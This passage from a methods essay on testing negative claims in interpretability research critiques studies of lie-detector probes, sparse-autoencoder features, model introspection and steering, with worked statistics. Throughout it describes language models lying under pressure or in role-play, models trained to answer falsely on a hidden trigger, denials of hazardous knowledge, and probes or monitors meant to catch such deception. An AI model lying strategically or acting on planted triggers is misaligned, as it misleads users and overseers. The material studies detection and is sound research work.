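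**Role-play.** MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts. In one of its prompts, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. All but the smallest rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

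Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. That label is wrong if the second conversation changed the belief. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen had no such effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

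Even simple cases can be ambiguous. In another MASK example, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and the model tells a visitor that they know but then invents reassuring details, such as a pest-control contractor. MASK labels the reply honest because the model admits the one fact being tested, while a judge that read the whole transcript called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge, but treating its verdicts as the correct labels would give it a perfect score by definition.

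The two labellings use different definitions of the property, so there is no a or b to estimate. A team can still run the equivalence test under each labelling. If the interval fits inside the margin both times, the negative claim holds under either definition. Otherwise, the team has to state which definition the claim depends on.

### What failure on role-played lies means

If a model playing a character does not intend to mislead anyone, a perfect detector of strategic deception should not flag its role-played lies, and the detector's AUROC on them should be 0.5. A useless detector would also score 0.5, so a negative result on role-play can't distinguish between the two. The result does show that the probe fails to flag falsehoods spoken in character, which can matter in itself because a user may believe a falsehood whatever the model's reason for saying it.

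von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, make this narrower property their target. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their 8,916 responses come from three models, half of them in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of 0.901 for separating true from false replies. But every false reply came with a character prompt and every true one with an ordinary prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328.

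Another test suggests that the probe doesn't follow the character's beliefs, because it scored 0.993 when a character privately held a false belief without any instruction to voice it. It scored only 0.141 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it, which suggests that it partly tracks obedience. A new linear probe, trained on data where obedience and truth conflict, reached 0.976 under the shared character prompt, so the information was available. But obedience doesn't fully explain the low scores, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the confounder tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 under the shared prompt.

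Only testing can show whether results for one kind of lie carry over to another. Luikham compared lies that a prompt requested with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told because the scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the incentivised lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the requested ones, while the best AUROC in the other direction was 0.918. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a standard probe scored 0.984 on one set of lies and 0.374 on another. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the second set, though the researchers picked it after seeing the test results. A team that had tested the standard probe only on the second set might have dismissed it, even though it was nearly perfect on the first.

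### Ways around the labelling problem

One reply is to ignore intent and ask only whether the model says something it believes to be false. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, takes this approach. Examples of such statements are easier to collect, and a detector for them would catch many strategic lies, though not deception by omission. But Smith and colleagues point out that these labels can be ambiguous too. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one part of the benchmark in which researchers trained models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. The model may believe that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

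Another part of the benchmark labels a reply as a lie if the model denies hazardous knowledge that it has shown elsewhere. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports that five kinds of probe trained on other lies scored between 0.12 and 0.19 there. Random label errors can't explain scores this low, although Cooney and colleagues do report label noise in the benchmark's harm-pressure data. A perfect probe would score 0.19 only if about 80% of the labels in each class were wrong. The probes must be responding to some systematic difference between denials and admissions, which could be the lying or the refusal to help.

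Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But a model may also lie without spelling it out. If a team labels those lies honest, the errors can make a working probe look like it fails. If the team leaves them out, a negative result covers only lies that the model spells out in its reasoning.

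The third option is to train a model to have a known behaviour. This changes what the model does but may leave its beliefs unclear. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to implant a belief, but this only works sometimes, so they still have to check whether the model holds it.

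The best evidence that a model holds a belief is behaviour that makes sense only if it does. One of Cooney and colleagues' models translates a user's first-person sentence into French with feminine endings, reasoning that the user is female, and then denies knowing the user's gender. If a probe misses this lie, that is stronger evidence that it does not track lying than if it misses a denial the model was trained to give automatically. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is partly circular, because proving that the model holds the belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore excludes lies that no method can expose.

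Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector's readings. If the detector helps, that model should win more than half the time. A team making a negative claim could check that a detector known to work raises the win rate, then run an equivalence test against 50% with the detector in question.

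## How can one show that a signal adds nothing to a simpler measurement?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest a game in which only one player sees the detector's readings, so the result shows what the readings add. Many negative claims about internal signals are comparisons of this kind. A team may want to know whether a probe would improve its existing text monitor, or whether SAE features would improve its existing probe.

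A signal's own AUROC doesn't show whether it adds anything to a simpler measurement. Suppose the signal and the simpler measurement each have an AUROC of 0.76, with normal distributions and equal spread. Their sum has an AUROC of 0.84 if their errors are independent, but the signal adds nothing if their errors are identical. Even a signal with an AUROC of 0.50 can help by cancelling noise in the simpler measurement, as in the decoder that Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe. If the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.6, combining them can raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81.

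### Testing the gain

The quantity to test is

Δ = AUROC(baseline + signal) − AUROC(baseline)

with both measured on the same held-out examples. "Baseline + signal" means a classifier fitted to both, such as a logistic regression on the two scores. The examples have to be new, because an extra input nearly always seems to help on the data used for fitting.

Using the same examples makes the difference much more precise than either AUROC. The usual method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, who published it in 1988. For each lie, find the share of honest answers that it outscores, before and after adding the signal. A lie that outscored 480 of 600 honest answers before and 486 after has a change of 0.01, and the average change over all lies is Δ. Then do the same for each honest answer, using the share of lies that outscore it. The standard error follows from how much these changes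 vary:

SE² = (variance of changes among lies)/n₁ + (variance of changes among honest answers)/n₀

A lie that is easy to detect raises both AUROCs, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference between them. If each AUROC has standard error s and the two estimates have correlation r, the difference has standard error s√(2(1 − r)).

Suppose a text monitor has an AUROC of 0.800 on 600 lies and 600 honest answers, and adding a probe raises it to 0.805. The team decided beforehand that a gain below 0.02 would not justify maintaining the probe. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.0128, and with a correlation of 0.95 the gain has a standard error of about 0.004. The null hypothesis is that the true gain is at least 0.02:

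z = (0.005 − 0.02)/0.004 ≈ −3.7

The p-value is about 0.0001 and the upper 95% limit on the gain is 0.012, so the team can say the probe adds less than 0.02. If the team had tested the two monitors on separate sets of the same size, the limit would have been 0.035, and it could not have ruled out a gain of 0.02. When the true gain is zero, 80% power requires about 150 examples per class if both monitors are tested on the same examples, and about 3,000 if they are tested on separate sets.

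A one-sided test is enough here because the fitted classifier can give a reversed signal a negative weight, so a useful signal in either direction appears as a gain. A claim that a fixed score doesn't track a property still needs both bounds. If examples come in groups, the team can use a cluster bootstrap of the gain.

If the monitor must meet a strict false-alarm limit, the team should test the gain in detection rate instead. Suppose the baseline catches 60 of 200 harmful conversations and the combination catches 64, adding 6 that the baseline missed and losing 2 that it caught. Only those 8 conversations affect the difference. The gain is 2 percentage points, with an upper 95% limit of about 4.3 points if both thresholds are fixed.

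A poorly fitted classifier can hide a real gain from the added signal. For example, adding thousands of SAE features to a classifier with few training examples may lower its AUROC even if some of the features are useful. Combining the baseline with a single score from a separately trained SAE probe reduces this risk. Running the whole procedure on a planted signal can show how large a gain it would detect.

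### The choice of baseline

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two Qwen3 reasoning models would answer hard mathematics problems correctly. They decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline that didn't use hidden states by 0.05. Their text baseline used eleven features, such as how often the model backtracks.

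| Predictor | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe beat the decision trees by about 0.036 on both models, with intervals entirely between zero and 0.05. With logistic regression on the same eleven features as the baseline, its lead would have been 0.059 and 0.071, and it would have passed. Subhnil and colleagues also added the probe's score to the text features, which raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe contributed something that the decision trees lacked.

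Leaving an obvious predictor out of the baseline, like using a weak method, can make a signal appear to add more than it does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested how well hidden states helped predict whether a model's answers to logic puzzles were correct. On 599 puzzles, adding hidden states to a baseline of the answer's length and the model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.177. When the baseline also included the number of proof steps and the length of the prompt, the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval of −0.031 to 0.098. This result is unresolved, because the second interval contains both zero and the original gain. On a separate set of 680 puzzles, the gain was still 0.106 with the fuller baseline.

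The baseline can also be too demanding for the decision being made. A probe may add nothing to a large language model that judges every reply, yet be able to replace that model at a fraction of the cost. To decide whether to replace it, the team should test whether the probe alone is worse than the model by more than an acceptable amount.

Choosing the baseline after seeing the results can bias the comparison in either direction. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with several kinds of baseline. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.98, which was 0.08 higher than the 0.90 for a score pooled from three judge models. The best single judge, picked afterwards, reached 0.965, which cut the lead to 0.018. However, the researchers had also used the evaluation data to pick the best of three probe types for each model, which favoured the probes.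 In another comparison the probes led by about 0.39, but the baseline was a list of 16 refusal phrases with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.49.

The best of many baselines can look stronger than it is by chance, which makes the new signal look more redundant than it is. With 12 equally good baselines, standard errors of 0.0128 and correlations of 0.9 between their scores, the highest score is about 0.007 too high on average, or about a third of the 0.02 margin in the earlier example. The team should therefore choose both the baseline and the version of the signal on validation data, then compare them once on the test set.

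### A gain bounded far below its target

*Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026) provides a much tighter negative result. The features come from a theory about how transformers encode each token's position. They measure how well angles defined by pairs of coordinates in a hidden state stay aligned across the prompt. In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B was given an official register with a project's status and an unverified note that contradicted it. The task was to predict whether the model would give any answer other than the registered status.

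The baseline combined facts about the prompt, the model's uncertainty, other geometric features and an ordinary hidden-state probe. Chachamovits fixed the whole procedure before scoring the test set of 1,136 cases, 175 of which were wrong answers. Adding the phase features to this baseline raised the AUROC from 0.7993 to 0.8002, a gain of 0.0009. The 99% interval for the gain, computed by resampling whole groups of related prompts, was −0.005 to 0.007. On a smaller model, the gain was 0.0002.

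The features had to add at least 0.05 to advance to further study. That threshold was a target for success, not an equivalence margin, but it was fixed in advance and the whole interval lies far below it. The gain would count as negligible even with a margin of 0.01. The interval is this narrow almost entirely because the comparison is paired. With only 175 positive cases, two separate test sets of this size would have given a 99% interval of roughly ±0.08, too wide to rule out a gain of 0.05.

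The result applies to one fitted version of the features, and the interval doesn't include variation from retraining. The features may still be informative on their own, because the baseline already contained a hidden-state probe that may carry the same information. A second test, on changes in the model's answers, tried 15 versions of the features. Only one improved on the baseline, by 0.0003, but the test reused development data and had no sealed evaluation.

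### Parity without a test

*Beyond Liars' Bench* reports "relative functional parity" between SAE features and raw activations but gives no uncertainty intervals for the comparison. According to its limitations section, the researchers relied on the direction of differences instead of exhaustive significance testing. Ordinary logistic probes trained on other lies had an average AUROC over four test sets of 0.50 with raw activations and 0.48 with SAE features. Both averages are near chance, so their similarity is little evidence of whether the SAE preserves information about lying.

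Probes trained and tested within each dataset are more informative. Their AUROCs were 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with raw activations and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with SAE features. These scores are close enough that the two representations may perform equally well, and a paired interval for each difference would show how much worse SAE features could still be. Even equal performance would only show that one representation can replace the other. Testing whether SAE features add anything would require combining them with raw activations.

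Li and colleagues word their claims more carefully, using a band of ±0.03 around zero to describe small differences between probes and judges but stating that it is not an equivalence margin. They also tested whether the probe was worse than its competitor by more than 0.03 in 50 comparisons. After resampling groups of related content, they ruled out a gap that large in 13 comparisons and found one in 12. The other 25 were inconclusive.

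Sample size explains much of this. With 1,000 examples, the typical interval in the original analysis extended 0.04 on either side of the estimate. Even a 90% interval would have extended about 0.033, too far to fit within ±0.03.

### The 2025 results on sparse autoencoders

Two negative reports changed many researchers' views of SAEs. The broader one, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), covers 113 classification datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. The researchers trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between classes in Gemma-2-9B, and compared these probes with five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

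Their main test simulates how a practitioner would choose a probing method. For each dataset, they picked the standard method that did best on validation data and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when training data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when labels were noisy and often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

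This design handles selection well, but averaging over all datasets can hide a useful exception. The gain is zero by construction wherever validation picks a standard method, so a gain of 0.02 on each of the 14 other datasets would appear as an average gain of 0.0025. The study plots 95% intervals for the average change but doesn't specify the smallest gain that would matter. Its data better support the claim that the signal gives no consistent advantage than the claim that it gives no advantage on any dataset.

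A separate experiment also shows that the result depends on the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could use it too. The paper mentions a sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If there were 46 datasets, the 95% interval for the 8.7% figure is about 3% to 20%.

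*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing when the two lead researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, tried harder to find a strong baseline. It also says that SAEs have not been getting better at this task over time. That claim is based on eight SAE designs, which showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant, so the question is better described as unresolved.

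In the other report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature did clearly worse, and probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but transferred less well.

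The baseline scored 0.999, so adding SAE features could improve it by at most 0.001, and this experiment couldn't show whether they contribute anything extra. It does show that they were a worse replacement for the raw activations. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, or 0.039 lower after the SAE was trained further on chat data. The report gives no confidence intervals for these losses. If the scores are AUROCs and the classes were about equal in size, a loss of 0.048 is more than ten standard errors if the prompts are independent, and about four if similarity among them cuts the effective sample size to a tenth. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other tasks and jailbreaks.

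The baseline had also benefited from the SAE. The team used SAE features to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removed such formatting differences before training either kind of probe. Smith and colleagues say that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels found that they could identify similar problems in their own datasets with ordinary probes, though existing SAE tools made the search easier.

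Later evidence is mixed. Subhnil and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate one part of a transformer layer with sparse features. They classified failed maths problems by whether the model could ever have solved them from the start. The AUROC was 0.721 with transcoder features and 0.646 with hidden states on the 8B model, and 0.667 and 0.580 on the 4B model. The transcoder input was 40 to 64 times wider than the hidden states, and the researchers didn't test a random encoding of the same width, so sparsity may not be the cause of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the 2025 findings to every task.

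### Choosing what to work on

Neither report claims to prove that SAEs are useless. Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now but keep SAEs as a tool. They found their own results "disheartening" but not enough to justify the change alone. They based the decision on a wider pattern, which included negative results from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat simpler methods.

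This reasoning doesn't need an equivalence test. A team choosing between projects compares their expected value, so it can turn down a project that might have succeeded. Suppose another year of SAE work has a 20% chance of raising a monitor's AUROC by 0.05 and otherwise does nothing, while a different project would almost certainly raise it by 0.02. The expected gains are 0.01 and about 0.02, so the second project is the better choice if those gains are all that matter. If researchers had to prove that a method can't help before dropping it, they would have to keep working on every resource-intensive method that nobody has refuted.

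The decision is also easy to reverse. Smith and colleagues say they could return to SAEs if someone made progress on the main problems, and they admit that it is hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Kantamneni and Engels also think it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions, since many scientific advances took years to produce useful results.

A reader of the post objected that even a perfect SAE might fail the probing test. The study used one layer for every task, chosen because the standard methods worked best there, and some concepts may consist of more features than the SAE probe was allowed to use. If the objection is right, the results are only weak evidence about whether SAEs can help discover unknown features or trace how a model computes an answer. The objection weakens the case for abandoning SAEs altogether, but someone who needs a classifier today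 still has good reason to start with an ordinary probe.

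## Do published negative claims in safety research survive these tests?

A paper that calls safety tools "blind", or reports that models cannot detect changes to their own computation, makes a factual claim and needs evidence for it, whereas a team can turn down a research project without proving that it would have failed. Four studies show how much that evidence varies. One gives no count of the lies it examined, and another has more than eleven thousand paired trials.

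### Deception features that stayed silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues claim that in the Secret Agenda game, SAE features with deception labels "rarely activated" while models lied, and that steering more than a hundred such features "failed to prevent lying".

For the first claim, the researchers don't report how many lies they inspected. They describe four labelled features as dormant in "most deception examples" from the game and in "select examples" of insider trading. Their appendix names the features and the tools but gives no transcript count and no comparison with honest speeches. The figure of 38 models doesn't indicate the size of the feature test, which used only Gemma. The behavioural trials, 2 to 30 per model, measured how often models lie, not what happens inside them. Within each version of the game, every trial also started from the same prewritten history, at the point where other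 players demand to know the model's faction, so repeated trials only sampled different replies to the same prompt.

Even the behavioural counts are uncertain. According to a note on the results chart, only 2 of 10 trials with Grok remained after an account closed, but the appendix gives 2 of 10 as the share of trials in which Grok 3 lied.

DeLeeuw and colleagues said that features fired "rarely", but didn't specify how often a feature would have to fire for its label to be right, or for it to be useful as an alarm. They also didn't report the number of lies, so readers can't work out an upper limit on the firing rate themselves.

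The prompt provided a simple positive control, because it introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and mentions deception several more times. A feature for the concept of deception should activate on some of those words. If it activated there but not during the lie, it probably responds to talk about deception and not to the act. If it never activated, either the label or the measurement is suspect. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report which happened. A fifth feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, did activate reliably during the lies. It may track lying, or it may respond to any speech in a game about hidden roles. Only testing it on honest speeches from the same game could distinguish these explanations.

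The steering claim has a similar gap. The researchers set features in Llama 3.3 70B to their minimum and maximum on a dashboard made by Goodfire, an interpretability company, but they don't report how many times they ran each setting. If they ran each once, a single lie would exclude only lie rates below 5% with 95% confidence, so steering could have cut the rate from nearly 100% to 10% without the researchers noticing. To show with the same confidence that one feature leaves the lie rate above 90%, they would need 29 lies in 29 runs. Single runs are more informative about the features as a group. If one run on each of 100 features always ended in a lie, the average lie rate across those features would be at least 97%, again with 95% confidence.

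The appendix also lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented lying, but the text became much less coherent.
- Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

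The last one is hard to square with a claim that deception-labelled features have no influence on lying.

As a control, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas. This shows that the dashboard can suppress a topic, but not that it can change a decision, least of all one made under instructions to play "ruthlessly to win".

Two other studies come closer to a suitable control. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered six deception and role-play features in the same model, again through Goodfire, and asked it whether it was conscious, with ten runs per setting. It nearly always answered yes when the features were suppressed, and far less often when they were amplified. One of the six is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods",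 and DeLeeuw and colleagues had pushed a feature with that label to both extremes without stopping the lie. The feature can therefore change what the model says about itself. But nobody knows whether the model is conscious, so the result doesn't show that the feature changes lying. Berg and colleagues also stayed between −0.6 and +0.6, where steering is most stable, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues report settings of −1 and +1, at which some outputs became incoherent.

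Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word to keep hidden and then asked for it. When they reversed ten concealment features together, the model revealed the word on every prompt where it had previously withheld it. Groups of ten other features from the same list had less effect. Steering can therefore flip a decision to conceal. This was a favourable case, because Lim and colleagues had selected the features for flipping outputs, and keeping a secret on instruction isn't the same as lying to win. Amplifying the features, which should have strengthened concealment, also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

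DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge the small number of trials. They also suggest that some of the incoherent outputs may have been successes, in which steering switched off lying and the ability to play the game together. Their data support a much smaller claim:

Four features chosen for their deception labels were mostly inactive when Gemma lied in one scripted game. In Llama 3.3 70B, setting deception-labelled features to their minimum one at a time left the lie in place or broke the output. The study does not report the number of lies in the first test or runs in the second, and it did not measure whether any labelled feature separates lies from honest speeches.

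### Models asked about their own computation

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, has far more data. Ferrara changes a model's activations while it processes a benchmark question, then asks the model whether its computation has changed. Paired sham runs use the same questions but leave the activations unchanged. If the answers carry information, the model should say "yes" more often after a real change.

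Ferrara tested eight open models and "found no such ability". The headline figure is an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, with a bound that puts the effect below 0.15 percentage points. All of those pairs come from two models, 7,570 from Qwen2.5-7B and 3,646 from Mistral-7B. The study's three main sets of data differ greatly in size:

| Data | Models | Different questions | Pairs | AUROC |
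|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model series | 2 | up to 384 | 11,216 | 0.5007 |
| Eight-model comparison | 8 | up to 24 | 508 | 0.417 to 0.527 by model |
| Wider range of layers and components | 3 | up to 16 | 1,113 | 0.5036 |

Ferrara's intervals come from resampling by question, which allows for the repetition. They can't show how much other models would differ.

**Near-constant answers.** For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC depends only on the rate of "yes" after a real change, H, and after a sham, F:

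AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

H − F was 0.0014, or about 16 extra "yes" answers in 11,216 pairs. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change, and Mistral-7B reported one in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Answers that hardly vary produce very small standard errors, and Ferrara's p-values imply a standard error of about 0.0002. If the models had said "yes" half the time, with independent answers, it would have been 0.0033. The tightest margin the data could support at the 5% level would then have been about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.11.

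Even 0.6 points is narrow enough to conclude that these two models' yes-or-no answers are useless for detecting the change. The additional precision arises because the models tend to repeat one answer, and a model that always answers "no" has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 regardless of what it could have detected.

Ferrara also reports d′, the difference between H and F after converting both with the inverse normal function. It is 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.022 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.0039 when the two are pooled. The pooled figure is lower because one model nearly always answers "no" and the other nearly always answers "yes". Their pooled rate of "yes" is therefore middling, and the same difference between H and F gives a smaller d′ at middling rates than at extreme ones. The AUROCs, 0.5005 and 0.5011, are not affected by this.

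The other six models are a larger problem. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.482 on 56 pairs. If the answers within a pair are independent, its 90% interval is about 0.40 to 0.56, too wide to fit within a margin of 0.45 to 0.55. For such models, the claim that none did better than chance rests on a non-significant result.

**Unreadable answers.** Ferrara didn't fix a margin in advance, and the 0.15 points are an exclusion bound. This does little harm because almost any practical margin would be wider. A bigger problem is that the bound covers only sampling error, and Ferrara excluded pairs with an unreadable answer. Counting those answers as "no change reported" moves the pooled d′ from +0.004 to −0.122, or an AUROC of about 0.48, a shift more than ten times the size of the bound.

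This happens because real changes produce more unreadable answers than shams do. Ferrara reports this and concludes that neither estimate shows detection. An overseer could still treat an unreadable answer as an alarm. In the three-model data, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after a real change and 11.1% after a sham, which gives an AUROC of about 0.517. This signal is weak, but it is further from chance than the yes-or-no answers.

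As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of change, then tested it on 100 runs altered with directions it had not seen in training and 100 unaltered runs. It classified all 200 correctly. The procedure can therefore detect a strong signal, but this doesn't show whether it would detect a weak one, such as a signal with an AUROC of 0.55.

A linear probe on the activations also detected the change, with 46 of 48 test cases correct for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 for Mistral-7B. At the later layers tested, it made no errors. Ferrara concludes from this that the failure lies in the path from the internal state to the verbal report. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of this exact change, while the ordinary models had none. The fine-tuned model, which also had labelled examples, succeeded. Lack of training would therefore explain the results just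 as well as a missing path.

**Stated confidence.** In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's answer was "no change" in all 94 altered and all 96 unaltered runs. But its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.620 in the altered runs and 0.858 in the unaltered ones. Stated confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

If a model is less sure that nothing has changed when something has, it is weakly detecting the change. Ferrara's definition of the detection score allows either a stated probability or a yes-or-no report. This model would have done better than chance with the stated probability, so the headline result depends on using the yes-or-no report.

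This AUROC was the largest of eight, with no correction for selecting it. It lies about 3.8 standard errors above 0.5, so correcting for eight comparisons would still leave a p-value near 0.001. However, the interval treats the 190 answers as independent, although they come from at most 24 questions. The model may also lose confidence after any disturbance, without identifying this particular one. Repeating the analysis on the thousands of runs in the two-model series would give a much firmer estimate.

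In a list of rules for interpreting outcomes, Ferrara writes that a null like this one "does not license a claim that the model lacks all introspective access". The abstract's "no such ability" is hard to reconcile with that rule. A version that follows it would be:

When Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave readable yes-or-no answers about changes to one layer, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC within 0.0015 of chance. The samples for six other models are too small to exclude modest effects. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.65.

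### Steering that hardly changed anything

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when language models see each other's answers. A model answers a multiple-choice question, learns that several peers disagree, and answers again. A revision is harmful if the model abandons a right answer and beneficial if it corrects a wrong one. Hu steered models along a direction associated with correct answers, hoping to block harmful revisions and keep beneficial ones. Hu claims that steering changes how often a model revises, but that harmful and beneficial revisions "move together".

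The design has strengths. Hu fixed an equivalence margin in advance and tested against it with two one-sided tests (TOST). The margin was ±5 percentage points on the gap between the change in harmful revisions and the change in beneficial ones. Each model answered 300 questions in each of three runs. Llama-3.1-8B passed at steering strengths from −2 to +2, and Qwen2.5-3B passed from −4 to +0.5. The changes below are in percentage points.

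| Model | Steering strength | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2 | −23.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4 | −63.1 | −30.3 | −32.8 |

Where the test passes, steering hardly changed either kind of revision. If steering Llama-3.1-8B at −2 had been perfectly selective, reducing harmful revisions by 1.3 points and leaving beneficial ones unchanged, the gap would have been 1.3 points, still well inside the margin. When steering has so little effect, the test can't distinguish perfectly selective steering from useless steering.

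The test is even easier to pass when both rates start near 100%. Before any steering, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 96% of its right answers and corrected 98% of its wrong ones. If steering raises both rates, the first can rise by at most 4 points and the second by at most 2. The difference between the two increases must then lie between −2 and +4 points, which is inside the margin. Rates near 100% also have small standard errors. In this sample, with about 580 right first answers and 320 wrong ones, the 90% interval extends roughly 2.6 points either side of the estimate. If both rates were near 50%, it would extend 8 points, which is too wide for any result to pass.

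Hu recognised this problem in one case, setting aside a result as uninformative because steering had pushed both groups of answers in Qwen2.5-32B to 100% accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. The same reasoning applies to the settings that left Qwen2.5-3B near its ceiling.

Once steering had a large effect on Qwen2.5-3B, harmful and beneficial revisions no longer moved together, as harmful ones fell about twice as much. Hu calls this asymmetry genuine but not a usable brake, because beneficial revisions fell too. Whether it is usable depends on how often the first answer is right. At a strength of +2, steering saves 23.6 of every 100 right answers and loses 12.8 of every 100 corrections. In this test, that raises final accuracy if more than about 35% of first answers are right. This doesn't make steering a good brake, because ignoring the peers would also raise accuracy if more than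 about half of first answers are right.

The best evidence for Hu's claim comes from steering Llama-3.1-8B with SAE features on the misconceptions test, where the starting rates left more room for change. At a steering strength of −2, harmful revisions fell by 4.8 points and beneficial ones by 5.3. At +4, harmful revisions fell by 16.6 points and beneficial ones by 6.6. The result for Qwen2.5-32B on science questions is unresolved, because the gap reached 7 points at mild strengths but only 56 first answers were wrong.

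When an intervention produces no effect, researchers need evidence that it changed what they meant to change and that the outcome could have changed in response. Here they could require steering to change the overall revision rate by at least 20 points before testing the gap. They could also build a selective brake by steering only on questions where the first answer was right. At +2 on Qwen2.5-3B, this should produce a gap of about 24 points, which the analysis should detect.

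*Ablation* studies, which remove part of a model, need similar checks. Ferrara describes the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component, so a behaviour may continue even though that component normally helps produce it. If the aim is to remove information, a newly trained probe should no longer be able to find it. A random intervention that disturbs the output equally is a useful comparison, but it is hard to get the size of the disturbance to match. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ferrara's random changes disturbed the next-word predictions by an amount within about 1% of the real changes, but in Mistral-7B they disturbed them about 40% more.

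Hu's results support this wording:

At strengths that changed revision rates by only a few points, steering never produced a gap larger than 5 points between harmful and beneficial revisions. At strengths that had large effects on Qwen2.5-3B, steering reduced the rates of both, and the harmful rate fell about twice as much.

### A biology trial with nine successes

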